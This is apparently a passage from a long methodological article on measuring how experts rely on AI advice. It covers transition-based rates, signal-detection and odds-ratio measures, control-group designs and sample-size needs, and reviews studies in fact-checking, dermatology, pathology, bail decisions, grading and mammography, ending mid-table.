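Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four come from medicine and involve dermatologists and people assessing colonoscopies. The others cover tasks such as spotting deepfakes, judging reviews and predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when a correct AI contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when a wrong AI contradicted them.

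That 80% is very close to the 83% in *DeepFact*, but comparing only resistance rates would miss a difference in how well the two groups handled AI advice. The pooled figures imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, so people in those datasets resisted wrong advice largely because they resisted advice in general. Using their own model, Berger and colleagues similarly find that people discriminate too poorly between good and bad advice and also use too little of it.

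The comparison does not show that PhD students judge advice better than dermatologists do. The tasks differed, and the agent in *DeepFact* gave a written rationale, whereas the AI in the pooled comparison gave only an answer, sometimes with a confidence level or probability.

A high *d*′ reflects what the expert already knew as well as any skill in judging rationales. The hits come from items the expert got wrong when working alone, and the false alarms come from items the expert got right. An expert who knows why an answer is right will find it easier to defend, however good or bad the agent's argument is.

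When counts are small, an expert may never be misled, which makes *F* zero and *d*′ infinite. Peh and colleagues avoid this by adding one half to the small counts. The usual version adds one half to each count and one to each total, so 4 out of 23 becomes 4.5 out of 24, and 32 out of 40 becomes 32.5 out of 41. This lowers *d*′ in *DeepFact* from 1.8 to 1.7, a small change compared with its rough 95% interval of 1.0 to 2.5.

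### Odds ratios and influence

Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to rates such as the resistance rate. They argue that the rates are harder to interpret and less precise, because each uses only some of the items. Their measure of *automation bias* compares the odds of a 100 with the odds of a 101, where *N* is the number of all items:

automation bias = [100 / (*N* − 100)] × [(*N* − 101) / 101]

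Here too, "100" and "101" are counts of transitions. Their measure of *self-anchoring bias*, the tendency to stick to one's own wrong answer, has the same form, with 010 in place of 100 and 011 in place of 101. The *DeepFact* counts give an automation bias of 4/139 × 124/19 = 0.19 and a self-anchoring bias of 8/135 × 111/32 = 0.21.

Campagner and colleagues treat values near or below 1 as no significant sign of bias. That is a generous standard. Automation bias equals 1 when 100s and 101s are equally common, so an expert who gives up four correct answers out of every ten that a wrong verdict challenges would still pass. (The paper states that a value of 1 corresponds to a resistance rate of zero. By its own formula, it corresponds to 50%, and the measure is infinite when the resistance rate is zero.)

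The gain in precision is doubtful too. Including all 143 items in the formula adds no information about what the experts did in the 23 cases where they could be misled. By the usual large-sample approximation, the logarithm of the automation bias measure has a standard error of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the logarithm of the plain odds of being misled (4 to 19). The correction and resistance rates are easier to explain, with no loss of precision.

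*AI decision impact* is more useful as a summary. It divides the odds of a correct answer with the AI by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means that accuracy improved. The experts in *DeepFact* started with 87 right and 56 wrong and finished with 115 right and 28 wrong, which gives (115/28) / (87/56) = 2.6. For most readers, though, it would be clearer to say that the experts made about one fewer error for every five items.

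Campagner and colleagues also measure how often people change their minds and in which direction. *Dominance strength* is the number of changes divided by the number of verdicts, which in *DeepFact* is 36/143, or 25%. *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. It ranges from −1 to +1, and in *DeepFact* it is (32 − 4)/36 = 0.78. They call a measure closely related to dominance strength "deference strength" and equate it with the switch fraction, but they divide by all verdicts instead of by disagreements. On the same data, dividing by all verdicts gives 25%, and dividing by disagreements gives 57%.

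The *influence index*, described earlier, compares how often experts agree with the AI before and after its advice, with both scores adjusted for chance agreement. It can't be calculated exactly for *DeepFact*, because the adjustment depends on how often the experts and the AI each answered "supported", and the transition table records only whether their answers were right. If chance agreement were 50%, the adjusted score would rise from 0.12 to 0.62, for an index of 0.50. The index measures only persuasion, so an AI that talks experts out of correct answers can also score highly.

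*Appropriate influence* is meant to fix this by measuring how far good reliance exceeds chance. It counts every 011, 101 and 001 as good reliance. It also counts a 111 if the expert became more confident after seeing the verdict, and a 000 if the expert became less confident. The correction and resistance rates ignore these last two cases, in which nobody changed an answer. But an expert who is already certain of a right answer can't become more confident, so the measure counts a 111 from that expert as a failure. It may therefore give the best experts poor scores on cases they already know, where their scores should be highest.

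### Weight of advice for numerical answers

For a numerical estimate, such as a percentage of tumour cells, researchers can use the weight of advice from the judge-advisor experiments:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI's figure of 50% and settles on 35% has given the advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why this weight is a better measure than how close the final estimate is to the advice. A pathologist who first estimated 49% and ignored the AI would still end up close to its figure.

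Many papers use the absolute values of both differences, which hides the direction of the change. A pathologist who moves from 30% down to 25% after seeing the advice gets the same 0.25 as one who moves up to 35%. Without the absolute values, the result for the first pathologist is −0.25, which shows that the estimate moved away from the advice.

The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the pathologist says 50%, the AI says 51% and the final estimate is 54%, the weight is 4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 participants, handled this in two ways. The first method dropped rounds where the gap between the advice and the first estimate was smaller than five units, limited each ratio to between 0 and 1, and then averaged by participant. The second fitted a single weight to all rounds. In that fit, a round's influence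 grows with the square of its gap, so a round with a gap of 20 counts 16 times as much as one with a gap of 5. The two methods can give different answers, so a paper should report which one it used.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the weight of advice is 1 if the expert switches and 0 if not, so its average over the disagreements is the switch fraction. For numerical estimates, researchers who know the true value can average the weight of advice separately for advice that was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and advice that was further away. These two averages are the counterparts of the correction rate and the misled rate.

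### How much can small counts show?

*DeepFact* has only four misled cases out of 23, so one more or one fewer would change the misled rate by more than four points. The 95% interval for the true rate among similar experts and claims runs from about 7% to 37%, and the two ends of that range lead to very different conclusions about how safe the arrangement is.

That interval, like those in the first table, uses Wilson's method, which works better with small counts than the textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Campagner and colleagues use a bootstrap instead, which can fail badly when an outcome never occurs. In one of their four studies, radiologists with low confidence who received the AI's advice without explanations changed their answers only for the better. The paper gives their dominance orientation as 1.0, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.0. Resampling data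 with no harmful changes can't produce one, so the interval doesn't reflect the uncertainty due to the small sample.

To estimate a misled rate of about 17% to within ten points, a study needs about 55 items where the expert is right at first and the agent is wrong. In *DeepFact*, only 23 of 143 known-answer items met both conditions. At that rate, a study would need about 340 known-answer items to get 55 that do. Researchers can reduce this number by choosing items they already know the agent gets wrong, but they can't then use those items to estimate the agent's accuracy.

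Testing whether accuracy improved is much easier. The same experts judged the same items twice, so the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the items where the answer changed from wrong to right or right to wrong. In *DeepFact*, 32 improved and four got worse. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a million. The gain was 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 27. The test shows that accuracy rose between the two answers, but not that the agent's verdicts caused the rise.

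All of these calculations treat the 143 items as independent, although the answers probably come from five experts. A common correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per expert and *ρ* is the correlation between items from the same expert. With about 29 items per expert, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 143 items to the equivalent of 60 independent ones. The interval for the gain then widens to roughly 8 to 31 points, which still excludes zero. The best remedy is to recruit more experts, because more items from the same five would reveal little about how other people behave.

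### Which measures do studies use?

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They searched two databases for peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards.

| Measure | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Correction rate (RAIR) | 10 |
| Resistance rate (RSR) | 9 |
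| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

These figures probably overstate how common the correction and resistance rates are in research on AI advice as a whole, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers without relevant expertise. The measures work equally well for specialists, but typical values from these studies may not apply to them.

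Over-reliance is the second most common measure on the list but has no agreed meaning. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compare the terms that different research traditions use in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. In what they call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, so both 000 and 100 count. The tradition behind the correction and resistance rates counts only 100.

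Raees and Papangelis give a third definition of over-reliance. A table in their review follows the traditional view, but the formula in their appendix divides the 100s by all initial disagreements. (The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, which would turn the pathologist's 0.25 into 4.) For the experts in *DeepFact*, the three definitions give 20/39 (51%), 4/23 (17%) and 4/63 (6%). A reader can't compare one of these percentages with another study's figure without knowing the denominator, and can recalculate it only if the researchers have published all eight counts.

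## How can we tell that the AI caused the change?

The experts in *DeepFact* got 28 more known-answer items right after the first audit round than before it. They saw the agent's verdicts between the two answers, but they also looked at the claims a second time, and people sometimes change an answer on a second look even without advice. To credit the agent with the improvement, researchers need to know what the experts would have answered the second time without seeing its verdicts.

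### Why answers change without advice

Experts who look at a claim again may correct a mistake or make a new one, whatever the agent says. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this when their experts relabelled claims about a month after the audits. These claims were not known-answer items, and the experts could see every agent's verdict and rationale. They gave the same label as before 92.7% of the time, so about 7% of labels changed although no new agent had checked anything. In the first audit round, the experts changed four of the 23 correct answers that a wrong verdict challenged. If correct answers were as unstable in that round as labels were in the relabelling, one or two of the 23 would have changed whatever the agent wrote.

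Experts also grow more familiar with the material between rounds. No group went through the same rounds without an agent, so the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% reflects both the agents' help and whatever the experts learned on their own.

A third cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by scores closer to the average. Suppose five experts each have a 60% chance of being right on any item, and each answers 29 items. Their scores will differ by luck, and the lowest of the five will be about 49% on average. If researchers then give the lowest scorer an AI for the next 29 items, that expert's score will probably rise to about 60% even if the AI is useless.

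The same thing happens with single answers. The correction rate covers only items that the expert got wrong at first. An expert who guessed between two answers on those items would get about half of them right by guessing again.

### Comparing experts with and without advice

The most direct remedy is a control group that takes a second look without the AI. All the experts first answer alone. The researchers then reopen the items and show the agent's verdict to a randomly chosen half of the experts. They run the agent on every item, so they know which verdict the other half would have seen and can still record all three digits. The harm caused by the agent is a difference between two rates:

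added misled rate = (share of right answers lost when experts see a wrong verdict) − (share lost when the wrong verdict stays hidden)

If experts lost 17% of these answers when they saw the agent's verdict and 7% when they didn't, the verdict would have caused ten percentage points of the loss.

A control group for *DeepFact* should also reopen a mixture of disputed and undisputed claims. The experts in the study reopened only claims that the agent disputed, and in a yes-or-no task, an expert who knows this can work out the agent's verdict. The experts had been wrong on 40 of the 63 disputed known-answer items, so anyone who reversed every reopened answer would have gone from 23 right to 40.

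An agent may be wrong more often on harder items, and a control group does not remove this problem. Experts might then respond differently to right and wrong verdicts because of the items' difficulty. Researchers can avoid this by preparing a right and a wrong verdict for every item and choosing at random which one each expert sees. This is easy when the AI returns only a label. An agent's wrong verdict also needs a rationale, and one written for the experiment may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than the agent's genuine mistakes.

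*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used a simpler version of this idea. It sampled 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each of two diagnostic models. This provided many examples of both correct and incorrect advice, but each case still came with only one piece of advice. The sampling also made the models look worse than they were, because participants saw advice that was right 50% of the time, while the models had scored 82% and 73% on test data.

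Researchers can also leave a wash-out period between the two answers, long enough for experts to forget the items. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the pathologists' unaided and aided estimates. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of 560 aided readings, the pathologist switched from the opposite side of this threshold to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 were to the right answer and 38 to the wrong one.

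Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. The unaided estimates missed the true percentage by about 14 points on average, so an expert could easily place an image with 30% tumour cells below the threshold one day and above it two weeks later. No group read the images twice without the AI, so the study cannot separate these chance changes from persuasion. The unaided reading also always came first, so any benefit from practice would make the AI look more helpful. Having half the pathologists use the AI first would have balanced out the effect of practice, although they might then have remembered some of its figures in the unaided round.

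### Three ways to introduce the AI

Most studies of advice from AI use one of three designs.

| Design | What researchers learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Experts answer, then see the AI's verdict | How each answer changed | How many answers would have changed anyway, unless there is a control group |
| Experts see the verdict at once | How often experts end up right, and how often they agree with the AI | What each expert would have answered alone |
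| Separate groups work with and without the AI | The AI's overall effect on accuracy | How many answers it turned from right to wrong |

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and in four they saw the advice at once. Some experiments used both designs. Most collected an initial answer because researchers need one to count switches or calculate a correction rate.

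Separate groups give the fairest estimate of the AI's overall effect because chance assigns the experts or cases to each group. But they reveal little about harm. Suppose that one group had worked alone in *DeepFact* and scored 60.8%, while another had worked with the agent and scored 80.4%. Let *p*₀ be the unaided accuracy, *p*₁ the aided accuracy and *h* the share of all items that the agent turned from right to wrong. Then:

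max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

Here *h* could lie anywhere from 0 to 19.6%. The agent could have corrected 19.6% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 39.2% and spoiled 19.6%, which would account for every error in the aided group. Both cases give the same two accuracy figures. In the before-and-after record, *h* is 2.8%, or four items.

Researchers can narrow the range by reporting accuracy separately for items the agent got right and items it got wrong. The agent got 39 items wrong. An unaided group with the experts' initial answers would have got 23 of these right, and an aided group with their final answers only 19, so the agent must have led to at least four wrong answers that would otherwise have been right. This raises the lower limit from 0 to 2.8% but leaves the upper limit at 19.6%. Accounting for sampling error would widen the range.

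Some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled had separate aided and unaided groups. For each case in these datasets, they calculated how much of the unaided group's disagreement with the AI disappeared in the aided group. If 40% of the unaided group and 25% of the aided group disagreed with the AI, the inferred acceptance rate is 15/40, or 38%. This is a net figure, because some people may have moved towards the AI while others moved away.

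They also set the rate to zero if the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the AI, if the aided group moved away from it, or if the ratio came out above one. A case where everyone already agreed with the AI provides no evidence about persuasion, so counting it as zero lowers the average. The pooled acceptance rates in the previous section depend partly on these rules.

### When nobody learns whether some decisions were right

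*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed statistical framework for comparing separate groups. The researchers tested it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether people who have just been arrested must post cash bail or can be released on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judges saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history.

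The experiment covered 1,891 first arrests. Judges made the same decision as the formula in 659 of 943 cases (70%) when they had not seen its recommendation, and in 716 of 948 (76%) when they had (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, an earlier version with the same title). The recommendations therefore seem to have changed some decisions, but the judges' error rate did not improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results as an illustration of the method.

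Measuring the error rate is difficult because researchers can see how people behave after release, but not how those held to cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment gets round this. Both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the recommendation release more of them, they must be imposing unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer. So:

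change in errors = (change in share released who get into trouble) − (change in share released who stay out of trouble)

Suppose that judges without the recommendation release 70 of every 100 people, of whom 15 get into trouble and 55 do not. With it, they release 72, of whom 14 get into trouble and 58 do not. Wrongful releases fall by one and unnecessary bail by three, so there are four fewer errors per 100 cases. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of errors in either group. If they consider unnecessary bail more or less serious than a wrongful release, they can multiply the reduction in unnecessary bail by a weight.

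A publisher that hears about errors only in the claims it prints could use the same method to test a fact-checking agent. The method would estimate the net change in errors but not the number of right decisions that became wrong, because counting those requires knowing how the same person would have decided the same case with and without the AI.

The framework also assumes that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests to make this more plausible. The assumption could easily fail for experts who read an agent's rationales, because a rationale about one claim may teach them something they can use on the next. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, one model suggested dengue fever far too often, and participants gradually chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice on a new case, so their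 "unaided" answers were no longer independent of the AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning each expert to work on all cases either with or without the AI, but this requires more experts.

### Does committing to an answer make experts more stubborn?

Asking experts for their own answer first could change how they treat the AI's advice. They may feel committed to their first answer, or may not want to reopen a finished case. If so, a transition table would underestimate the AI's influence in workplaces where experts see its verdict from the start.

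Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing it and could then revise them.

Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that initially differed from the AI's. Their final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, compared with 91% for the group that saw the AI's answers immediately, a small but statistically significant difference. When the AI reported a finding, the answer-first group marked it as present 65% of the time and the other group 71%.

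Answering first seemed to help the radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt them about as much when it was right. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the answer-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. With so few radiologists, this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for the answer-first group and 91% for the other.

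The experts in *DeepFact* also answered first, but they switched in 57% of disagreements, so answering first does not by itself stop experts from changing their minds. The radiologists, however, saw only a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score for each finding, with no written rationale.

The evidence from lay people is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments. In one, answering before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions. Another found no difference, and in the third, people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI-written summaries of user reviews. The summaries had the most influence on people who saw them first, and often didn't change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews. Because opinions have no right answer, the experiment shows that order matters but not which order leads to better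 judgements.

An organisation that shows experts the verdict immediately should therefore not assume that the misled rate from an answer-first study applies to its staff. It could add a third group that sees the verdict immediately and compare that group's final accuracy with the answer-first group's.

### Could the same answer every time score just as well?

Someone who answered "unsupported" to every known-answer item in *DeepFact*, without reading anything, would get all 120 planted errors right.

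| Who or what answers | Correct, of 143 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 87 | 61% |
| First agent alone | 104 | 73% |
| Experts after the first audit round | 115 | 80% |
| "Unsupported" every time | 120 | 84% |
| Experts after the second audit round | 122 | 85% |

So the experts could have improved a great deal just by growing more suspicious after seeing an agent find fault with many claims. The transition table doesn't distinguish between planted errors that experts reject out of general suspicion and those they reject because of the agent's evidence.

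The published totals don't show how well the experts could tell true claims from planted errors. After the first audit round, they could have been right on anywhere from all 23 true claims and 92 planted errors to no true claims and 115 planted errors. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on true claims and on planted errors, would be 88% in the first case and 48% in the second. Anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

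However, always answering "unsupported" would have been wrong for most of the full set of claims. Huang and colleagues report that 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported, and adding the 120 planted errors raises the share to about 41%. A reviewer trained on the known-answer items could therefore learn a habit of answering "unsupported" that does badly in real work.

The problem is just as serious when positive cases are rare. In the veterinary study, only 91 of the 1,320 combinations of image and finding were positive. Someone who marked every finding as absent would have missed every abnormality but still been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists. Any study that reports accuracy should also report the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

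The AI's mix of answers can affect reliance too. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 lay people in the United Kingdom diagnosed invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. Each participant worked through 60 cases with each model.

| Measure | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
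|---|---|---|
| Share of correct advice | 50% | 50% |
| Correction rate | 55% | 12% |
| Resistance rate | 58% | 75% |

The two models gave equally accurate advice in the experiment, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that participants noticed that the second model was one-sided and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

Participants also had a good reason to doubt the dengue advice. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but it was common among the test cases. Someone who took the instructions into account would have rejected many correct diagnoses and lowered the correction rate. Researchers should therefore match the mix of items to what they tell participants, or at least tell them that the test set is unusual.

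### When the official answer is wrong

Every digit in a transition depends on the reference answer. If that answer is wrong in a yes-or-no task, all three digits flip, so a correction (011) becomes a misled case (100) and a successful resistance (101) becomes a stubborn error (010). Small counts are especially sensitive to such errors. If the reference answers for two of the 32 corrections in *DeepFact* were wrong, those two would become misled cases, and the misled rate would rise from 17% (4 of 23) to 24% (6 of 25).

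The experts agreed with all but one of the known answers, though only after the researchers had revealed them. A stronger check would be to have new experts judge the items without seeing the known answers.

Reference answers are often less certain in medicine. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it, and they deliberately chose images on which the panel disagreed. The panel's agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some participants scored as wrong may have seen something that most of the panel missed, so the researchers also reported results for the findings on which they expected the least disagreement.

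Ben-Michael and colleagues judged decisions in the bail experiment by what happened after release. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, even if that person would also have got into trouble after paying bail. They acknowledge that a full assessment would have to consider what would happen under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

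### How many items and experts does a study need?

Only items where the expert was right and the agent was wrong count toward the misled rate. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of finding no misled cases among *n* such items would be 0.9 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 29. A study with no misled cases therefore needs at least 29 of these items to put the rate below 10% with 95% confidence. It needs 46 with one misled case and 61 with two.

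*DeepFact* had 143 items, of which 23 were informative. Even if the experts had resisted every wrong verdict, the study could have shown only that the misled rate was below about 12%. If the same share of items were informative, a study would need about 180 known-answer items to get 29 informative ones.

Showing that the agent caused the harm requires far more items. Suppose the true rate at which experts lose correct answers is 17% when they see a wrong verdict and 7% when they only take a second look. To have the standard 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 160 informative items in each group. If the share of known-answer items that are informative is the same as in *DeepFact*, that means roughly 1,000 known-answer items per group.

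These numbers rise further when answers from the same expert or report are correlated. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements with an AI from only 27 people, using a regression method that allows for similar answers from the same person. It tested whether the link between initial confidence and adopting the AI's answer differed between two kinds of support. The estimated odds ratio was 0.94 (95% interval 0.56 to 1.59), so the data could not rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

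Fogliato and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling radiologists rather than individual answers, because the 10,560 answers in the answer-first group came from only eight people. This accounts for how the results might differ with other radiologists, but not with a different set of 40 images, which would require resampling the images too.

In *DeepFact*, each expert checked a different set of three reports, so a low score could mean either that the expert was weak or that the reports were difficult. Having two experts check every report would help separate the two. But in the team's pilot work, second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. So the second expert would have to know the field equally well and answer without seeing the first expert's labels.

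## How often do wrong verdicts mislead experts?

The experts in *DeepFact* abandoned 17% of the correct answers that a wrong verdict contradicted. Doctors in an experiment with a similar design abandoned about twice that share. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who assess skin conditions in their work. Each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After each answer, the physician saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language-model agent the researchers built, and the guideline or textbook passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

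Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. All eight transitions can be worked out from the published totals.

| Transition | Count, of 736 |
|---|---|
| 111 (right throughout) | 467 |
| 110 (needless reversal) | 6 |
| 101 (resisted) | 31 |
| 100 (misled) | 17 |
| 011 (corrected) | 110 |
| 010 (unmoved) | 61 |
| 001 (recovered) | 0 |
| 000 (shared error) | 44 |

CORA contradicted a correct answer 48 times, and the physician accepted its wrong verdict in 17 of those cases, a misled rate of 35%. The 95% interval (22% to 49%) overlaps with the one for *DeepFact* (7% to 37%), so the true rates may be closer than the observed ones.

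The correction rate was also lower, at 64% compared with 80%. Together, the two rates give a criterion of almost exactly zero and a *d*′ of about 0.7, compared with 1.8 in *DeepFact*. The physicians were no more inclined to switch than the *DeepFact* experts, but they were worse at telling CORA's good answers from its bad ones.

The study had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without CORA. However, when CORA agreed with a correct answer, physicians changed that answer in only 6 of 473 cases (1.3%). The rate without any advice would be higher, because agreement is reassuring and CORA probably made its mistakes on harder questions. Still, second thoughts alone are unlikely to account for the 35%.

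These physicians reviewed every answer, whereas the experts in *DeepFact* reopened only the disputed ones. The physicians could therefore have noticed errors they shared with CORA, but they corrected none of the 44. Reviewing everything does not seem to help much if the AI has just confirmed the expert's mistake. The physicians' catch rate was 34% (31 of 92).

### The same cases as 35% or 2%

CORA misled the physicians in 17 cases. That is 35% of the correct answers it contradicted, 18% of its wrong answers and 2.3% of all decisions. Studies often report the share of all decisions, which can make experts look much harder to mislead than they are.

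In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 experts estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images with and without an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 38 of the 560 aided readings, which the paper reports as an "automation bias rate" of 7%. Those 560 readings include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert had been wrong from the start, so the 7% is not the share of correct answers that wrong advice overturned.

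The paper does not report how many readings had a correct expert and a wrong AI, but its figures allow a rough lower limit for the misled rate. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images. If it was on the correct side of the 25% threshold for those ten and on the wrong side for the other ten, the 28 experts received wrong advice in 280 readings, and the 38 changes are 14% of these. The true denominator is probably a good deal smaller, because some of the AI's errors will not have crossed the threshold and some experts will have been wrong on their own. The misled rate is therefore probably well above 14%, although some of the changes were chance variation between two readings of the same image.

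The experts gave less weight to poor advice. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 and their own 0.26 in their final estimate. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth, they gave it a weight of 0.30 and their own 0.64. Regression to the mean would produce part of this difference even if the experts had ignored the AI.

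### Doctors who received faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

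Doctors offered the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered the faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6). This is an average over all six cases, and only three had altered recommendations in the faulty set. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference on the altered cases was about 37 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the faulty advice may have lowered accuracy even more among those who read it.

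Even so, 37% would not be a misled rate. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis with no advice, and missed it with the faulty recommendation, widens the gap even though the planted error changed nothing. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

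In two studies, wrong advice made health professionals' diagnoses less accurate than no advice did. In the first, a randomised study of written cases by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes the second, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals.

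A comparison group matters because doctors often make the same mistakes as the AI even when they haven't seen its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half the consultations, chosen at random.

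When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor saw the suggestion and 39% if it was hidden (both adjusted estimates). So about 70% of the matches that look like deference would probably have occurred anyway, perhaps because the doctor and the AI were given the same misleading symptoms. The 17-point difference could be due to the AI or to chance, since the odds ratio of 2.08 has a 95% interval from 0.89 to 5.19, which includes 1 (no effect).

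### Teachers who corrected an AI's marks

People may defer to a wrong answer whether it comes from a person or an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether an AI's errors are harder to correct than a colleague's. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work that had already received 5 out of 10. They told a random half that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an algorithm had.

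The mark was always wrong by three points. In the "harsh" version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, while in the "lenient" version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A checklist beside the work showed which answers were correct, so the teachers only had to add them up.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away.

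| Error | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the paper's headline figure is a 22% larger distance with the AI label, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted difference is 0.20, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

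The label probably mattered less than the wrong mark. Even when teachers thought a colleague had been too harsh, their own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair one, despite the checklist. They did worse with lenient marks under both labels. No group graded the work without seeing a mark, so some of this distance may reflect teachers who would not have followed the checklist anyway. Several said they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

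Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a harsh AI mark as a sign of competence. Their evidence is weak because they asked about the marker's ability only after the teachers had given their own mark, and the teachers rated the human marker as more able than the AI in both versions.

The experiment's main outcome is an average distance, which could grow because more teachers kept the AI's 5 or because the same number corrected it less fully. It therefore doesn't establish that teachers were less likely to correct harsh AI marks, although the paper and *AI blind spot*, a summary by Monash Business School at one of the researchers' universities, both say so. The teachers also gave no mark of their own before they saw the 5, so the experiment can't provide a misled rate.

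### Does expertise protect?

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the best-known evidence, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

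| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
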